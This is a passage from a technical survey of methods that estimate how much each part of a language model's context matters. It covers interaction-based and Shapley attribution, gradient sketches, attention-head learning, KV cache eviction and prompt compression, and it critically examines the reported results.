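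SPEX uses three such families. It needs about 20,000 runs for 100 units and, by Kang and colleagues' formula, about 38,000 for 1,000 units. On film reviews, HotpotQA and a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic, SPEX predicted the effects of random removals up to 20% better than methods that score each unit separately. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when many coefficients are large and may need too many runs for many applications.

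*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large coefficients tend to be hierarchical. The researchers observed that if a set of three units has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. ProxySPEX removes units at random, fits gradient-boosted trees to the results, and extracts the coefficients from the trees. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the predictions of the full set of trees.

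Butler and colleagues tested run counts that correspond to about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 units. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX fitted the models' responses roughly 15 to 25% better than LASSO, and its advantage grew with the number of runs. The evidence for hierarchy is narrower, coming from 20 examples each of sentiment classification and image captioning. The models were a small classifier and a model that matches images to captions, neither of which generates text. Butler and colleagues demonstrated the tenfold reduction in runs on the same two tasks, although ProxySPEX also beat LASSO on question answering with Llama models.

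Double negation violates the hierarchy assumption in the idealised case above, where the pair has a large coefficient and the single units have none. A decision tree grows by choosing the single unit that most improves its predictions, and at the start neither word improves them on its own. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly on functions with sparse but non-hierarchical interactions.

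Even with this reduction, ProxySPEX needs many times more runs than ContextCite. The extra runs may be worthwhile for explaining one puzzling answer, but they are hard to justify for every request to a search system.

### Shapley values by sorting

Some methods choose a value function simple enough that exact Shapley values can be computed without repeatedly removing context. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) runs the model over the context once and builds a nearest-neighbour datastore, which records the model's internal vector at each position and the token that comes next. To attribute a generated token, the method finds similar vectors in the datastore and checks whether the same token follows them. The Shapley values for this kind of lookup can be calculated with a formula that only requires sorting the entries by distance.

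TokenShapley's values are exact for the lookup, but not for the model itself. Deleting an entry from the lookup, like evicting one from the KV cache, leaves that token's influence on later vectors intact. TokenShapley suits questions such as where a particular number or name came from, but it does not measure what would happen if the token were missing.

*MaxShapley* (December 2025) is designed for paying the websites behind AI-written search answers. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the average of its highest ratings for each key point. The remaining calculations use only these ratings, so they require no more model runs.

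Suppose the answer has one key point, that a bridge opened in 1932. The ratings for how well each source supports it are 1.0 for a newspaper report, 0.7 for a council history and 0 for an article on another bridge. The method splits the first 0.7 equally between the report and the history, because both are rated at least that high, and gives the remaining 0.3 to the report. The Shapley values are therefore 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the answer has several key points, the method does this for each one and averages the results.

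MaxShapley rates every source against every key point, which takes one call per pair unless a single prompt covers several pairs. On 100 MuSiQUE questions, which require combining facts and had six sources each, the overlap between its top-ranked sources and human relevance labels was 0.88, where 1 means identical. It used 5.4% as many tokens as an exact Shapley calculation that regenerated and graded an answer for every subset of sources. Kernel SHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar overlap. On the full MuSiQUE dataset, which includes questions with longer chains of reasoning, MaxShapley's overlap was lower but still above 0.70.

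Human relevance labels are a favourable test for MaxShapley, because both the labels and its ratings concern what the text supports. MaxShapley's ranking agreed strongly with the exact Shapley ranking on two of three datasets and moderately on the third. But the exact ranking was also unreliable, because small differences in wording led the grading model to give two answers with the same meaning scores of 0.3 and 1.0.

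MaxShapley never removes a source, so its scores do not estimate marginal value as defined by removal. A source that repeats something the model already knew gets full credit, as Trinh and colleagues would want. A misleading source that makes the answer worse gets zero rather than a negative score. Taking the best single rating also misses cases where two sources support a key point only in combination. The scores are therefore better suited to dividing money among publishers than to deciding what to cut from a prompt.

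### Replacing removals with derivatives

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove how many computations are enough to estimate all leave-one-out effects at once. Their algorithm first makes removal gradual by giving each unit a weight w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). Every attention head multiplies its attention to the unit by 1 − w, then renormalizes. Setting w = 1 is equivalent to deleting the unit while leaving all other tokens at their original positions.

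The log probability of the fixed response, φ, is now a smooth function of the weights. It therefore has a Taylor expansion around the full context, where all weights are 0:

φ(w) = φ(0) + Σᵢ Gᵢwᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + higher-order terms

Gᵢ is the gradient, which shows how φ responds to slightly weakening unit i. Tᵢⱼ describes how units i and j interact. Removing unit i alone means setting its weight to 1 and leaving the others at 0, so only the terms that involve no other unit remain:

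φ(without i) = φ(0) + Gᵢ + Tᵢᵢ + Tᵢᵢᵢ + …

One backward pass through the model gives Gᵢ for every unit. Computing Tᵢᵢ separately for each unit would take n computations and save nothing. Liaw and colleagues estimate all the Tᵢᵢ terms together with random sketches, which are small random summaries of a large table of numbers.

For the second-order terms, the algorithm draws a random number gᵢ for each unit. By differentiating the gradient in the direction of these numbers, it obtains the sum Σⱼ Tᵢⱼgⱼ for every i at once. It then multiplies each sum by gᵢ:

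gᵢ · Σⱼ Tᵢⱼgⱼ = Tᵢᵢgᵢ² + terms with gᵢgⱼ for other units j

The average of gᵢ² is 1 and the average of gᵢgⱼ is 0, so the expected result is Tᵢᵢ. The other terms add noise, which is largest for units that interact strongly with others. Higher orders work similarly but require complex-valued random numbers.

The algorithm repeats this with several sets of random numbers, discards the most extreme results, and averages the rest. It also uses the sketches to estimate how noisy each unit's score is. For the noisiest units, it measures the effect of removal directly.

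### The stability assumption and the bounds

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which Gunn introduced earlier in 2026 for measuring the influence of training data. The size of the r-th order terms is the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. Stability requires this size to be at most α(B)/Bʳ for every positive number B, where α(B) does not depend on r. The proof uses B = 4, so the bound shrinks by a factor of four with each order. This justifies stopping after a few orders and limits the noise in the sketches.

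The number of calls can stay the same as contexts grow only if α(4) does not grow with them. The total squared influence of all units then has a fixed limit, so even a very long context can contain only a limited number of influential units. This seems plausible for a short answer found in one place, but less so for a long summary that draws on sentences throughout a document.

Under stability, the algorithm estimates all n leave-one-out effects to within an error proportional to ε, with any fixed probability of success such as 99%, using on the order of

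min( n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε )

calls. The number of calls stops growing once the context is long enough, although each call still has to process the whole context. A direct adaptation of Gunn's method would need on the order of log(n)/ε² calls, ignoring smaller factors. The improvement comes from sketching the gradient instead of φ itself, which leaves less to chance.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They consider functions with only second-order terms, where each call gives the product of the table T and a chosen vector, and the leave-one-out effects are the entries on T's diagonal. For some stable functions of this kind, any procedure needs at least the order of calls given above to estimate the whole diagonal to within ε. Since a call gives at least as much information as an ordinary run with some units removed, the bound also applies to methods that use only such runs.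 The bound describes the worst case, so a function with extra structure, such as only a few relevant units, may need fewer calls. It also doesn't cover algorithms that inspect the model's internal computation in other ways.

"Order of" leaves out large constants. With the constants used in the proof, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence require about 92,000 calls. For any context with fewer units than that, the algorithm would remove each unit directly, so the guarantee does not yet help with contexts of ordinary length. Liaw and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, and far fewer calls may be enough in practice.

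Each call also takes much more computation than a forward pass. It runs the model forwards, differentiates backwards to get the gradient, and then differentiates the gradient to higher orders in a random direction. Computing N orders takes on the order of N log N times as many operations as a normal evaluation, and about N times the memory. The method requires the model's weights and control over its attention, so a customer who only receives text or log probabilities from a provider cannot use it.

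Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on one prompt with Llama-3.2-1B. The prompt contained 12 short news items, and the question was about a ceramic coating described in the seventh. They ranked the items by gradient, directly measured the effect of removing the seventh, and kept it in the prompt while sketching the other 11. Each of 128 trials used 8 sketches and averaged the middle six results.

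The estimated size of the Taylor terms fell over the four orders tested, which is consistent with stability. With the same number of sketches, estimates based on the gradient varied less than those based on φ alone. The estimated noise tracked the actual variation between trials and was somewhat higher in the cases shown.

The authors call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that brute force may be faster at this size. Removing all 12 items takes only 12 ordinary evaluations, while a trial takes 8 higher-order calls and one evaluation. The claim of independence from context length depends on α(4) staying constant as contexts grow, which a single prompt can't show. A more informative test would use contexts with thousands of units and check a random sample of the estimates by direct removal.

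Liaw and colleagues contrast their guarantee with earlier methods, which they describe as heuristics without formal accuracy guarantees for modern models. This is a little unfair to ContextCite, because the theorem behind its k log n runs also guarantees accuracy if its assumption holds. ContextCite assumes that few units are relevant and that their effects are additive, whereas Liaw and colleagues assume stability, which allows interactions as long as their total size is limited. Neither assumption has been established for language models in general.

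### Cost, access and guarantees

In the table, n is the number of units and k the number that matter.

| Method | Computation | Access | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | n + 1 forward passes | Log probability of a given response | Exact |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes in tests | Log probability of a given response | Accurate with order k log n runs if effects are additive and k is small |
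| AttriBoT | Up to 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, or more | Weights of the model or of a smaller relative | None, except that caching alone is exact up to rounding |
| SPEX | About 20,000 runs for 100 units | A numerical output score | None proved; needs few large interactions |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 units | A numerical output score | None proved; needs few, hierarchical interactions |
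| TokenShapley | One pass over the context, then lookups | Internal vectors | Exact Shapley values for the lookup, not for removal |
| MaxShapley | At most one rating call per source and key point, plus splitting the answer | Text only | Exact Shapley values for the support ratings, not for removal |
| Gradient sketches (Liaw and colleagues) | Order √(log(1/ε))/ε higher-order derivative calls, or n evaluations if fewer | Weights and control over attention | All leave-one-out effects within order ε, with high probability, if the model is stable |

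## Can signals from a single run stand in for removal?

Generating a response already produces a record of how the model used its context. For every new token, each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the model's internal state changes. One backward pass adds the gradient. Any of these signals can serve as a proxy for the measured effect of removing a unit, and they take little compute to obtain. But they all come from a run in which the unit was present, so they may not accurately predict what the model would do without it.

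### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the outcome changes when a token's embedding changes very slightly. Deleting the token is a large change, so the gradient may predict its effect badly.

Suppose we can gradually lower a passage's strength w from 1 (present) to 0 (removed), and the log odds of the correct answer are 12w − 6. The answer has probability 0.9975 with the passage and 0.0025 without it, so removal lowers its log probability by 6.0. But at w = 1 the slope of the log probability is only 0.03, so a gradient method would predict a fall of 0.03, about 200 times too small. The probability is so close to 1 at full strength that weakening the passage slightly barely changes it.

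In this example the problem disappears if we use log odds as the outcome, because their slope is 12 at every strength. Rescaling the outcome doesn't help if the model's response to the passage is flat near full strength and drops only at lower strengths.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that a derivative can be zero while a larger change in the same direction still alters the output. They therefore add second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes and together form a table called the Hessian. In the example above, adding second derivatives raises the predicted fall only from 0.03 to 0.21, still far from 6.0, because they are also local measurements.

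HETA scores each earlier token's influence on one target token by combining three quantities:

score = flow × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × information loss)

HETA computes the flow by tracing attention through the layers from the earlier token to the target, accounting for the size of the value vectors. It estimates the curvature by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which avoids building the full matrix. For the information loss, it masks the token and measures how much the predicted distribution for the target changes. Masking is a form of removal, so HETA is not strictly a single-run method.

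Masking is also the most useful of the three parts on its own. Pramanik and colleagues compared the top-scoring tokens with tokens that two language models had marked as evidence. Masking alone reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for flow, 0.68 for curvature, and 0.89 for all three combined.

HETA becomes slow on long inputs. With 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples and had a faithfulness score of 0.58. This score is higher when deleting the top-ranked tokens makes the prediction collapse sooner. Splitting each input into overlapping windows of 512 tokens cut the time to 690 seconds and the score to 0.54. Adding a simplified Hessian gave 580 seconds and 0.55. The same combination scored 0.59 in another experiment at the same length, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence. Windows also discard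 effects between distant parts of a text, which are often the reason for running attribution on a long input.

The full version took 1.2 seconds per example, which is surprisingly short for a method that masks every token. Running even the smallest of the four tested models once for each of 2,048 masked tokens would take about 40 seconds on the same type of GPU at its peak 16-bit speed, with the KV cache reused. The reported times therefore can't include a separate run for every token, and a straightforward implementation would be much slower.

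First derivatives can still be useful for ranking tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* relies on them, and its methods did well in the tests with padding tokens. A gradient can put tokens in roughly the right order even when its estimates of the size of each effect are badly wrong.

### Learning which attention heads to use

Attention weights require even less work than gradients because the model computes them anyway. The simplest proxy averages them over all heads. In tests of ContextCite, this average identified influential sentences well for some models and badly for others.

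A likely reason is that attention heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows three heads of Phi-3.5-mini as it answers a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head attends mostly to the three distances that appear in the answer, while the other two attend mostly to words that seem unrelated. Averaging across heads mixes the useful head's weights with those of the others.

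The AT2 method learns how much to rely on each attention head. For each head, it adds up the attention that a sentence's tokens receive, averaged over the tokens of the response. The sentence's score is a weighted sum of these totals, with one learned coefficient per head. To find the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of many training texts and measures the log odds of the original response each time. It chooses the coefficients that make the scores, summed over the parts that remain, correlate best with these measurements.

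ContextCite has to fit new weights for each text because they apply to that text's sentences, while AT2 learns coefficients for the model's attention heads and can reuse them on new texts. Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite would need the same number for 2,000 responses at 32 runs each, so AT2 needs less computation for anyone who attributes more than 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of a forward pass, even if it has to recompute the attention weights.

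AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted to each text using many removals, and better than gradients or average attention. This held for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and when attributing a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to steps in its trace. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than pruning based on 32 removals per question.

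This is good evidence that attention contains most of the information needed, provided that removals are used to learn how to interpret it. But AT2 is a linear surrogate, so it can't distinguish redundant passages from complementary ones. It also uses only direct attention from the response. If a passage shaped a sentence early in a reasoning trace and the answer draws only on that sentence, the attention from the answer to the passage may be close to zero. AT2's coefficients are fixed, so they can correct for such indirect effects only on average.

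### The effect of deleting one cached token

Attribution happens after the response exists, but a system that manages a KV cache has to estimate each entry's value earlier, because it discards entries to make room for text the model hasn't written yet.

Evicting tokens from the cache can save a lot of memory. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, calculate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model needs about 43 gigabytes to cache a single 131,072-token context, nearly a third of the memory its weights take up. Keeping only 128 tokens would reduce the cache to about 0.1% of that size.

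For one attention head and one query, the immediate effect of a deletion has an exact formula. A query is the vector that the current token uses to look up earlier ones. The head compares it with each stored key, turns the results into attention weights a₁, a₂ and so on that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the stored values:

o = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Deleting token j removes the term aⱼvⱼ. The remaining weights sum to 1 − aⱼ, so the head divides them by that amount to make them sum to 1 again:

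o without j = (o − aⱼvⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

Subtracting the original output gives the change:

change = aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ) × (o − vⱼ)

In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) prove this formula and use it to choose which tokens to keep. The first factor grows with the token's attention, and the second is the distance between the current output and the token's value. Even a token with a lot of attention has no effect if its value equals the output, because removing it leaves the average unchanged.

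If three tokens have attention weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 1, 1 and 4 instead of vectors, the output is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.6.

| Deleted token | Attention | Value | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 1.86 | 0.26 |
| Third | 0.2 | 4 | 1.00 | −0.60 |

Deleting the first token moves the output as far as deleting the third, although the first has two and a half times as much attention. A system that ranks tokens by attention would evict the third, while one that ranks them by the formula would evict the second.

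The formula covers only one deletion at a time. Deleting the first two tokens together leaves only the third and raises the output to 4. This change of 2.40 is almost three times the sum of the separate changes. The first two tokens have the same value, so each can replace the other, like the two passages that dated the bridge. Deleting the first and third together changes the output by −0.60, even though their separate changes add up to zero.

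The formula also covers only the output of one head. Later layers may amplify the change or cancel it. In many models, several heads share each cache entry, so an eviction affects all of them. Go and Park add up the scores for these heads, which gives an upper limit on the change in that layer's attention output but no limit on the change in the final answer.

Most seriously, attention weights omit how a token's importance changes over time. Each set of weights applies to only one query, and every new token brings a new query. A cached fact may get no attention for a thousand tokens and then determine the answer.

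### Which queries should decide?

Early eviction methods relied on past queries. H2O (2023) adds up the attention each token has received so far, and SnapKV (2024) uses the attention from the last part of the prompt. Gould and van den Hengel (2026), in *Back from the Future*, point out that attention totals reinforce themselves, because only tokens still in the cache can collect more.

Go and Park ranked a model's attention heads by how strongly each focused on a single position in the prompt over the whole response, then tried to predict this ranking from one token. The last token of the prompt gave an average rank correlation of 0.58, and the first generated token gave 0.77. On programming problems, the first generated token gave only 0.41. Responses to these problems began with an average of about five formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens a code block, and the first token with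 actual content gave 0.77.

PeekKV therefore lets the model generate up to its first content token before compressing the prompt's cache. The attention at that token determines how much memory each group of heads receives, and the deletion formula determines which tokens each group keeps. The next table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy and the share of the cache that remained. RULER tests retrieval and counting in long synthetic texts, LongBench mixes question answering, summarization and code, and HumanEval consists of programming problems. CriticalKV-HeadKV is an earlier combination of methods that requires profiling each model in advance.

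| Method | RULER (10%) | LongBench (1.5%) | Calls with several tools (20%) | HumanEval (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.9 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| H2O | 19.2 | 42.0 | 5.0 | 56.7 |
| SnapKV | 70.4 | 42.2 | 4.0 | 37.8 |
| CriticalKV-HeadKV | 81.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 67.1 |
| PeekKV | 89.9 | 48.7 | 40.0 | 72.0 |

Go and Park discarded the tokens generated during the peek and made the model generate them again from the compressed cache, so those tokens gave PeekKV no unfair advantage in the comparison.

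On RULER, most of PeekKV's advantage came from how it divided memory among heads. Replacing its token choices with ones based on signals from the prompt lowered the score by only 0.6 points, but using those signals to divide memory among heads as well brought the loss to 11.2 points. Token choice mattered more on HumanEval, where the corresponding losses were 5.5 and 9.8 points.

A single token also may not show everything that later tokens will need. On RULER, with only 3% of the cache kept, observing a second content token raised accuracy by 6.2 points, mostly in tasks that involve words scattered through the text or many similar facts. On Mistral 7B at the same budget, CriticalKV-HeadKV beat PeekKV by 3.8 points.

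LORE-KV, a method from Bilal and colleagues, looks further ahead by sampling four possible continuations of eight tokens each. It averages the squared size of the deletion effect over the queries in these continuations, giving somewhat more weight to continuations that seem reliable. It then combines this average with scores from the end of the prompt, evicts the lowest-scoring tokens, discards the continuations and starts the real response.

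With a 128-token cache, Mistral 7B averaged 35.87 on LongBench when only queries from the prompt were used to score tokens. Using one continuation raised the average to 39.81, and using four raised it to 40.28. The full cache reached 42.51, and AnDPro, a strong earlier method that also takes the values into account, reached 38.96. Bilal and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from using future queries, and that the deletion score and the reliability weights are minor refinements.

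LORE-KV's benefit varies widely. For Llama 3.1 8B on LongBench with the same budget, LORE-KV and AnDPro scored nearly the same, at 46.11 and 46.06. On RULER, LORE-KV's lead for the same model grew from 3.25 points with 16,000-token contexts to 11.65 with 128,000. LORE-KV took between 1.46 and 2.77 times as long per request as AnDPro. The extra time seems justified for a very long prompt and a very small cache, but not as a default.

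Systems such as LookaheadKV instead train a predictor of future use. This avoids sampling continuations for every request, but Bilal and colleagues note that such predictors require training for each model. If the predictor is trained to forecast attention, even a perfect forecast would rank the third token in the example above last, although deleting it changes the output as much as deleting the first.

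### Evicting parts of a reasoning trace

A reasoning model fills most of the cache with its own text, so the system has to keep evicting tokens while the model writes, and scoring them must take very little compute and memory. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention save memory by never storing the full table of attention weights, so a scoring method that reads this table loses part of that advantage.

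*LongFlow* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a custom program that calculates attention and picks a token to evict in the same pass. It scores each token by multiplying its attention weight by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in its value vector, using only the current query. The score assumes that consecutive queries are similar and that removing one token hardly changes the remaining attention weights.

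The second assumption is weak because the error can remain large relative to the score. Su and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the evicted token's attention shrinks, but the score shrinks at the same rate. For a token with very little attention, deletion changes the output by about aⱼ(o − vⱼ), whereas LongFlow measures the size of aⱼvⱼ. If the token's value equals the output, deleting it has no effect, but LongFlow still gives it a positive score. In the three-token example, the LongFlow scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which correctly place the second token lowest but place the third well above the first.

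With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 16,000-token outputs and a cache of 3,200 tokens, LongFlow generated text 11.8 times as fast as a system that kept the full cache, partly because many more requests fitted into memory at once.

Su and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of about 1.3 points for the larger Qwen3-8B with this cache size. That average weights every question equally, and 1,318 of the 3,063 questions are school mathematics problems on which LongFlow lost no accuracy. If each of the eight benchmarks is weighted equally, the loss is about 5.5 points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the number of correct answers fell from 14 to 8. Thirty problems is a small sample, but the losses are concentrated where one would expect long reasoning to matter most.

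Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, tried a signal from the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. They first measured importance by removal. In correctly solved problems, they overwrote 32 tokens of the trace at a time, had the model answer again, and marked the segment as important if the answer changed. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, large changes in the hidden state tended to occur at important tokens in layers 7 to 13, but at tokens the model could do without in layers 18 to 25. Changes in the layers they chose from these two groups tracked importance more closely than attention totals did.

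EpiKV's basic score for a token is the change at layer 10 minus the change at layer 21, each measured relative to the preceding text. The system calculates this score once, when the model writes the token. The full method also checks which tokens are in current use. Every 128 tokens, if the cache is over its limit, it recomputes the last eight queries at one layer and compares them with the stored keys. EpiKV never needs the full attention matrix, so it runs with standard attention implementations.

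The following results are accuracies on 495 competition problems from MATH-500, with caches of 512 or 1,024 tokens. RaaS is an earlier method that keeps the tokens recent queries attended to.

| Method | Llama 8B, 512 | Llama 8B, 1,024 | Qwen 7B, 512 | Qwen 7B, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eviction | 69.9 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| EpiKV | 66.5 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| EpiKV without current queries | 57.8 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 70.7 |
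| RaaS | 64.8 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 69.9 |
| H2O | 56.6 | 66.7 | 52.5 | 65.3 |
| LongFlow | 44.0 | 62.4 | 33.1 | 58.4 |

LongFlow does poorly here, but these caches are much smaller than the ones Su and colleagues used. With a cache of 4,096 tokens, LongFlow matched the other methods on the Llama model.

Current queries help mainly by reducing the number of problems the model fails to finish. With 1,024 tokens and no eviction, the Llama model gave 60 wrong answers and failed to finish 89 problems within the length limit. Under EpiKV without current queries, it again gave 60 wrong answers but failed to finish 122 problems. In one unfinished problem, it found the correct answer, 2220, repeated it hundreds of times, and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit. With current queries, the number of unfinished problems fell to 91.

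Kolawole and Smith had checked their hidden-state score against real removals, but it still missed this failure. They had tested whether the answer would change, not whether the model would stop. When they filled spare room in the cache with the next-best tokens by the same fixed score, the model looped more and was less accurate in most of their tests. So a proxy can predict one outcome well and another poorly, even on the same traces.

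Seemingly minor details of the intervention also matter. When Kolawole and Smith renumbered the surviving tokens to close the gaps, H2O looped on every problem at the smallest budget. It solved more than half of them when the tokens kept their original positions.

### Predicting the past from later text

Gould and van den Hengel start from redundancy instead of attention. If the later text makes an earlier token easy to guess, the cache probably still contains its information. They define a token's counter-causal surprise as

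sᵢ = 1 − P(xᵢ | all later tokens)

and evict the tokens with the lowest surprise. A language model normally predicts forwards, so they estimate this probability by reversing the attention mask. The model processes the cached tokens in their original order, but each position can attend only to later ones. The extra pass reuses the stored keys and values and requires no training. A version that uses only the last layer is seven to nine times as fast and took as little as 7.9 milliseconds for a 512-token cache on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a small loss of accuracy. Gould and van den Hengel report results that match or beat earlier eviction methods.

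In principle, this approach handles duplicates better than leave-one-out scoring, which measures the effect of deleting each token separately. If two sentences give the year a bridge opened, the second makes the first predictable, but the first can't make the second predictable because it comes earlier. The method should therefore evict one copy and keep the other, whereas leave-one-out scoring may evict both.

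Surprise doesn't measure usefulness, however. A random serial number is almost impossible to guess from later text, so the method will tend to keep it whether or not anyone asks about it. The estimate is also indirect, because the model never learned to predict backwards. In addition, the stored entries of later tokens may already contain traces of the token being scored. For eviction, those traces are partly an advantage, because they remain in the cache after the token is evicted. But they make the score unsuitable for estimating what would happen if the token had never been in the context.

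## What is lost when low-scoring context is cut or compressed?

Prompt compression shortens the text before the model processes it, so unlike KV cache eviction, it leaves no traces of what it removes. This makes it a good test of value estimates, because if the scores are right, cutting the lowest-scoring units should reduce performance only slightly.

Accuracy after compression doesn't reliably show whether the scores are right. It can fall even if every leave-one-out score is correct, because the compressor may cut both of two redundant passages. It can also stay the same when the scores are worthless, if the model can answer correctly without the text.

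### Deleting what a small model can guess

Selective Context (2023) runs a small language model over the prompt and calculates each token's self-information, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the token after reading the text before it. It then deletes the units of text with the lowest scores, on the theory that a reader could have guessed them. Many papers instead use perplexity, which is 1/p for a single token and so ranks tokens in the same order.

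LLMLingua, from the same year, first sets how much of each part of the prompt to keep, dropping whole examples if necessary. It then deletes the most predictable tokens from the rest, one segment at a time, calculating each segment's token probabilities from the already shortened text before it.

LLMLingua-2 (2024) replaces these probabilities with a trained classifier. GPT-4 compressed a set of training texts, and a smaller model that reads text in both directions learned to predict which tokens GPT-4 would keep. For a new prompt, the program keeps the tokens with the highest predicted chance of being kept, up to the target length. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) compared LLMLingua-2 with the older methods on sets of several documents. LLMLingua-2 took about 0.6 seconds per input, while each of the older methods took about 4.5 seconds.

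None of these methods checks what the answering model does without the deleted text. LLMLingua-2 also scores a passage the same way whatever the user asks.

### Predictability is not importance

A token can be easy to predict and still matter to the task. Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Do not delete the backups". A small model might give "not" a probability of 0.6 after "Do", and "backups" a probability of 0.01 after "the". Their self-information would be 0.7 and 6.6 bits, so a compressor that removes the lowest-scoring tokens first would remove "not" before "backups". Deleting a predictable word is harmless only if the reader infers it, and a model that reads "Do delete the backups" has no reason to infer a missing "not". *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) also distinguishes a token's local predictability from its contribution to the task.

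Johnson (2026), in *The Perplexity Paradox*, uses this distinction to explain why code seemed to survive compression better than mathematics in an earlier study. Python keywords are hard to predict for a model trained mostly on ordinary language, so a compressor keeps them. In "The farmer has 15 apples", the number fits a familiar pattern, so the compressor may delete it even though the calculation depends on it. However, the sentence makes it likely that some number will follow, but not that the number will be 15, which weakens the argument.

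To test the explanation, Johnson measured the perplexity of 723 tokens from code and reasoning prompts. These are some of the results:

| Type of token | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python keywords | 928,636 | 6,108,486 | 46 |
| Content words | 11,697 | 108,283 | 105 |
| Numbers | 9,195 | 58,973 | 54 |
| Function words such as "the" | 1,652 | 7,005 | 36 |

The data don't support Johnson's conclusion that numbers are more predictable than content words, because the difference between the two means is about 2,500 and its standard error is about 13,000. Even the mean for Python keywords is only about one standard error above zero. A few extremely improbable tokens dominate all of these averages, so medians would have been more informative.

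Johnson also reports that the tokens the compressor kept had a mean perplexity of 143,768, compared with 2.03 for those it removed. The compressor therefore tends to delete predictable tokens, but these figures don't show whether the deleted tokens mattered.

Johnson shortened prompts from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and ran 300 trials at each length. With the full prompt, 54.7% of the programs passed their tests. The pass rate fell to 42.7% with 70% of the tokens, 32.3% with 60%, 23.3% with 50%, 11.3% with 40% and 3.7% with 30%. This is a steady decline, with about two fifths of the successes already lost at 60%. It conflicts with the earlier study's finding that code loses almost nothing as long as at least 60% of the tokens remain, although Johnson regards the new results as confirmation.

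In another experiment, Johnson added the function's signature (its name and parameters) back to heavily compressed prompts. Restoring these few tokens raised the pass rate from 5.3% to 39.3% and reduced errors caused by undefined names from 86.1% to 6.1%. Johnson didn't test uncompressed prompts with the signature added, so some of the gain may come from information that the original prompts didn't make clear. The result also fits poorly with Johnson's explanation, since the compressor had apparently deleted some of the code tokens that it was supposed to keep.

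So the general point that predictability differs from importance is sound, but Johnson's evidence for this particular mechanism is weak. A simple rule about word types is unlikely to fix the problem. *DiffuMask* (2026) found that, in a small sample of prompts, the words its trained pruner removed had roughly the same mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech as the original text.

### When the task never needed the text

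Pruning harms some tasks much more than others. Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, used LLMLingua-2 to shorten long prompts from an average of 10,300 tokens to 3,000. Summaries stayed about as good, even when the compressor removed more than four fifths of the text. But when the model had to identify a passage by its number, accuracy sometimes fell below 50%, because the compressor had deleted the paragraph numbers. Classification from examples in the prompt got worse by up to 52%, probably because the compressor removed the patterns that distinguish the classes.

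Scores also held up on a trivia dataset and a dialogue-summarization dataset, but models did just as well on both with no examples in the prompt. Tasks like these can't show whether a compressor keeps the right tokens, since any selection would have scored about as well. Mistral 7B even improved on some questions after compression, but its full prompts had exceeded its 8,000-token limit, so it had never processed all of the text.

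Compression also didn't reliably save time. For a 70-billion-parameter model on an optimized serving system, it made the first token arrive up to 1.4 times as fast with 16,000-token prompts. For prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, it saved no time or made the response slower. Even if a deletion doesn't harm the output, its net value is negative when finding what to cut takes longer than processing the text.

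### Passages that make the answer worse

A retrieved passage can also have negative value, like the article about the wrong bridge. A passage's value is E₂ − E₁, the quality of the answer with the passage minus the quality without it.

Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, measure E₁ with no documents and E₂ with a single document, but define utility as

max(E₂ − E₁, 0)

This turns every negative value into zero. If a model scores 0.6 without a passage, a passage that leaves the score at 0.6 and a passage that lowers it to 0.2 both have a utility of zero. A system that chose passages by utility would not favor the harmless passage over the harmful one.

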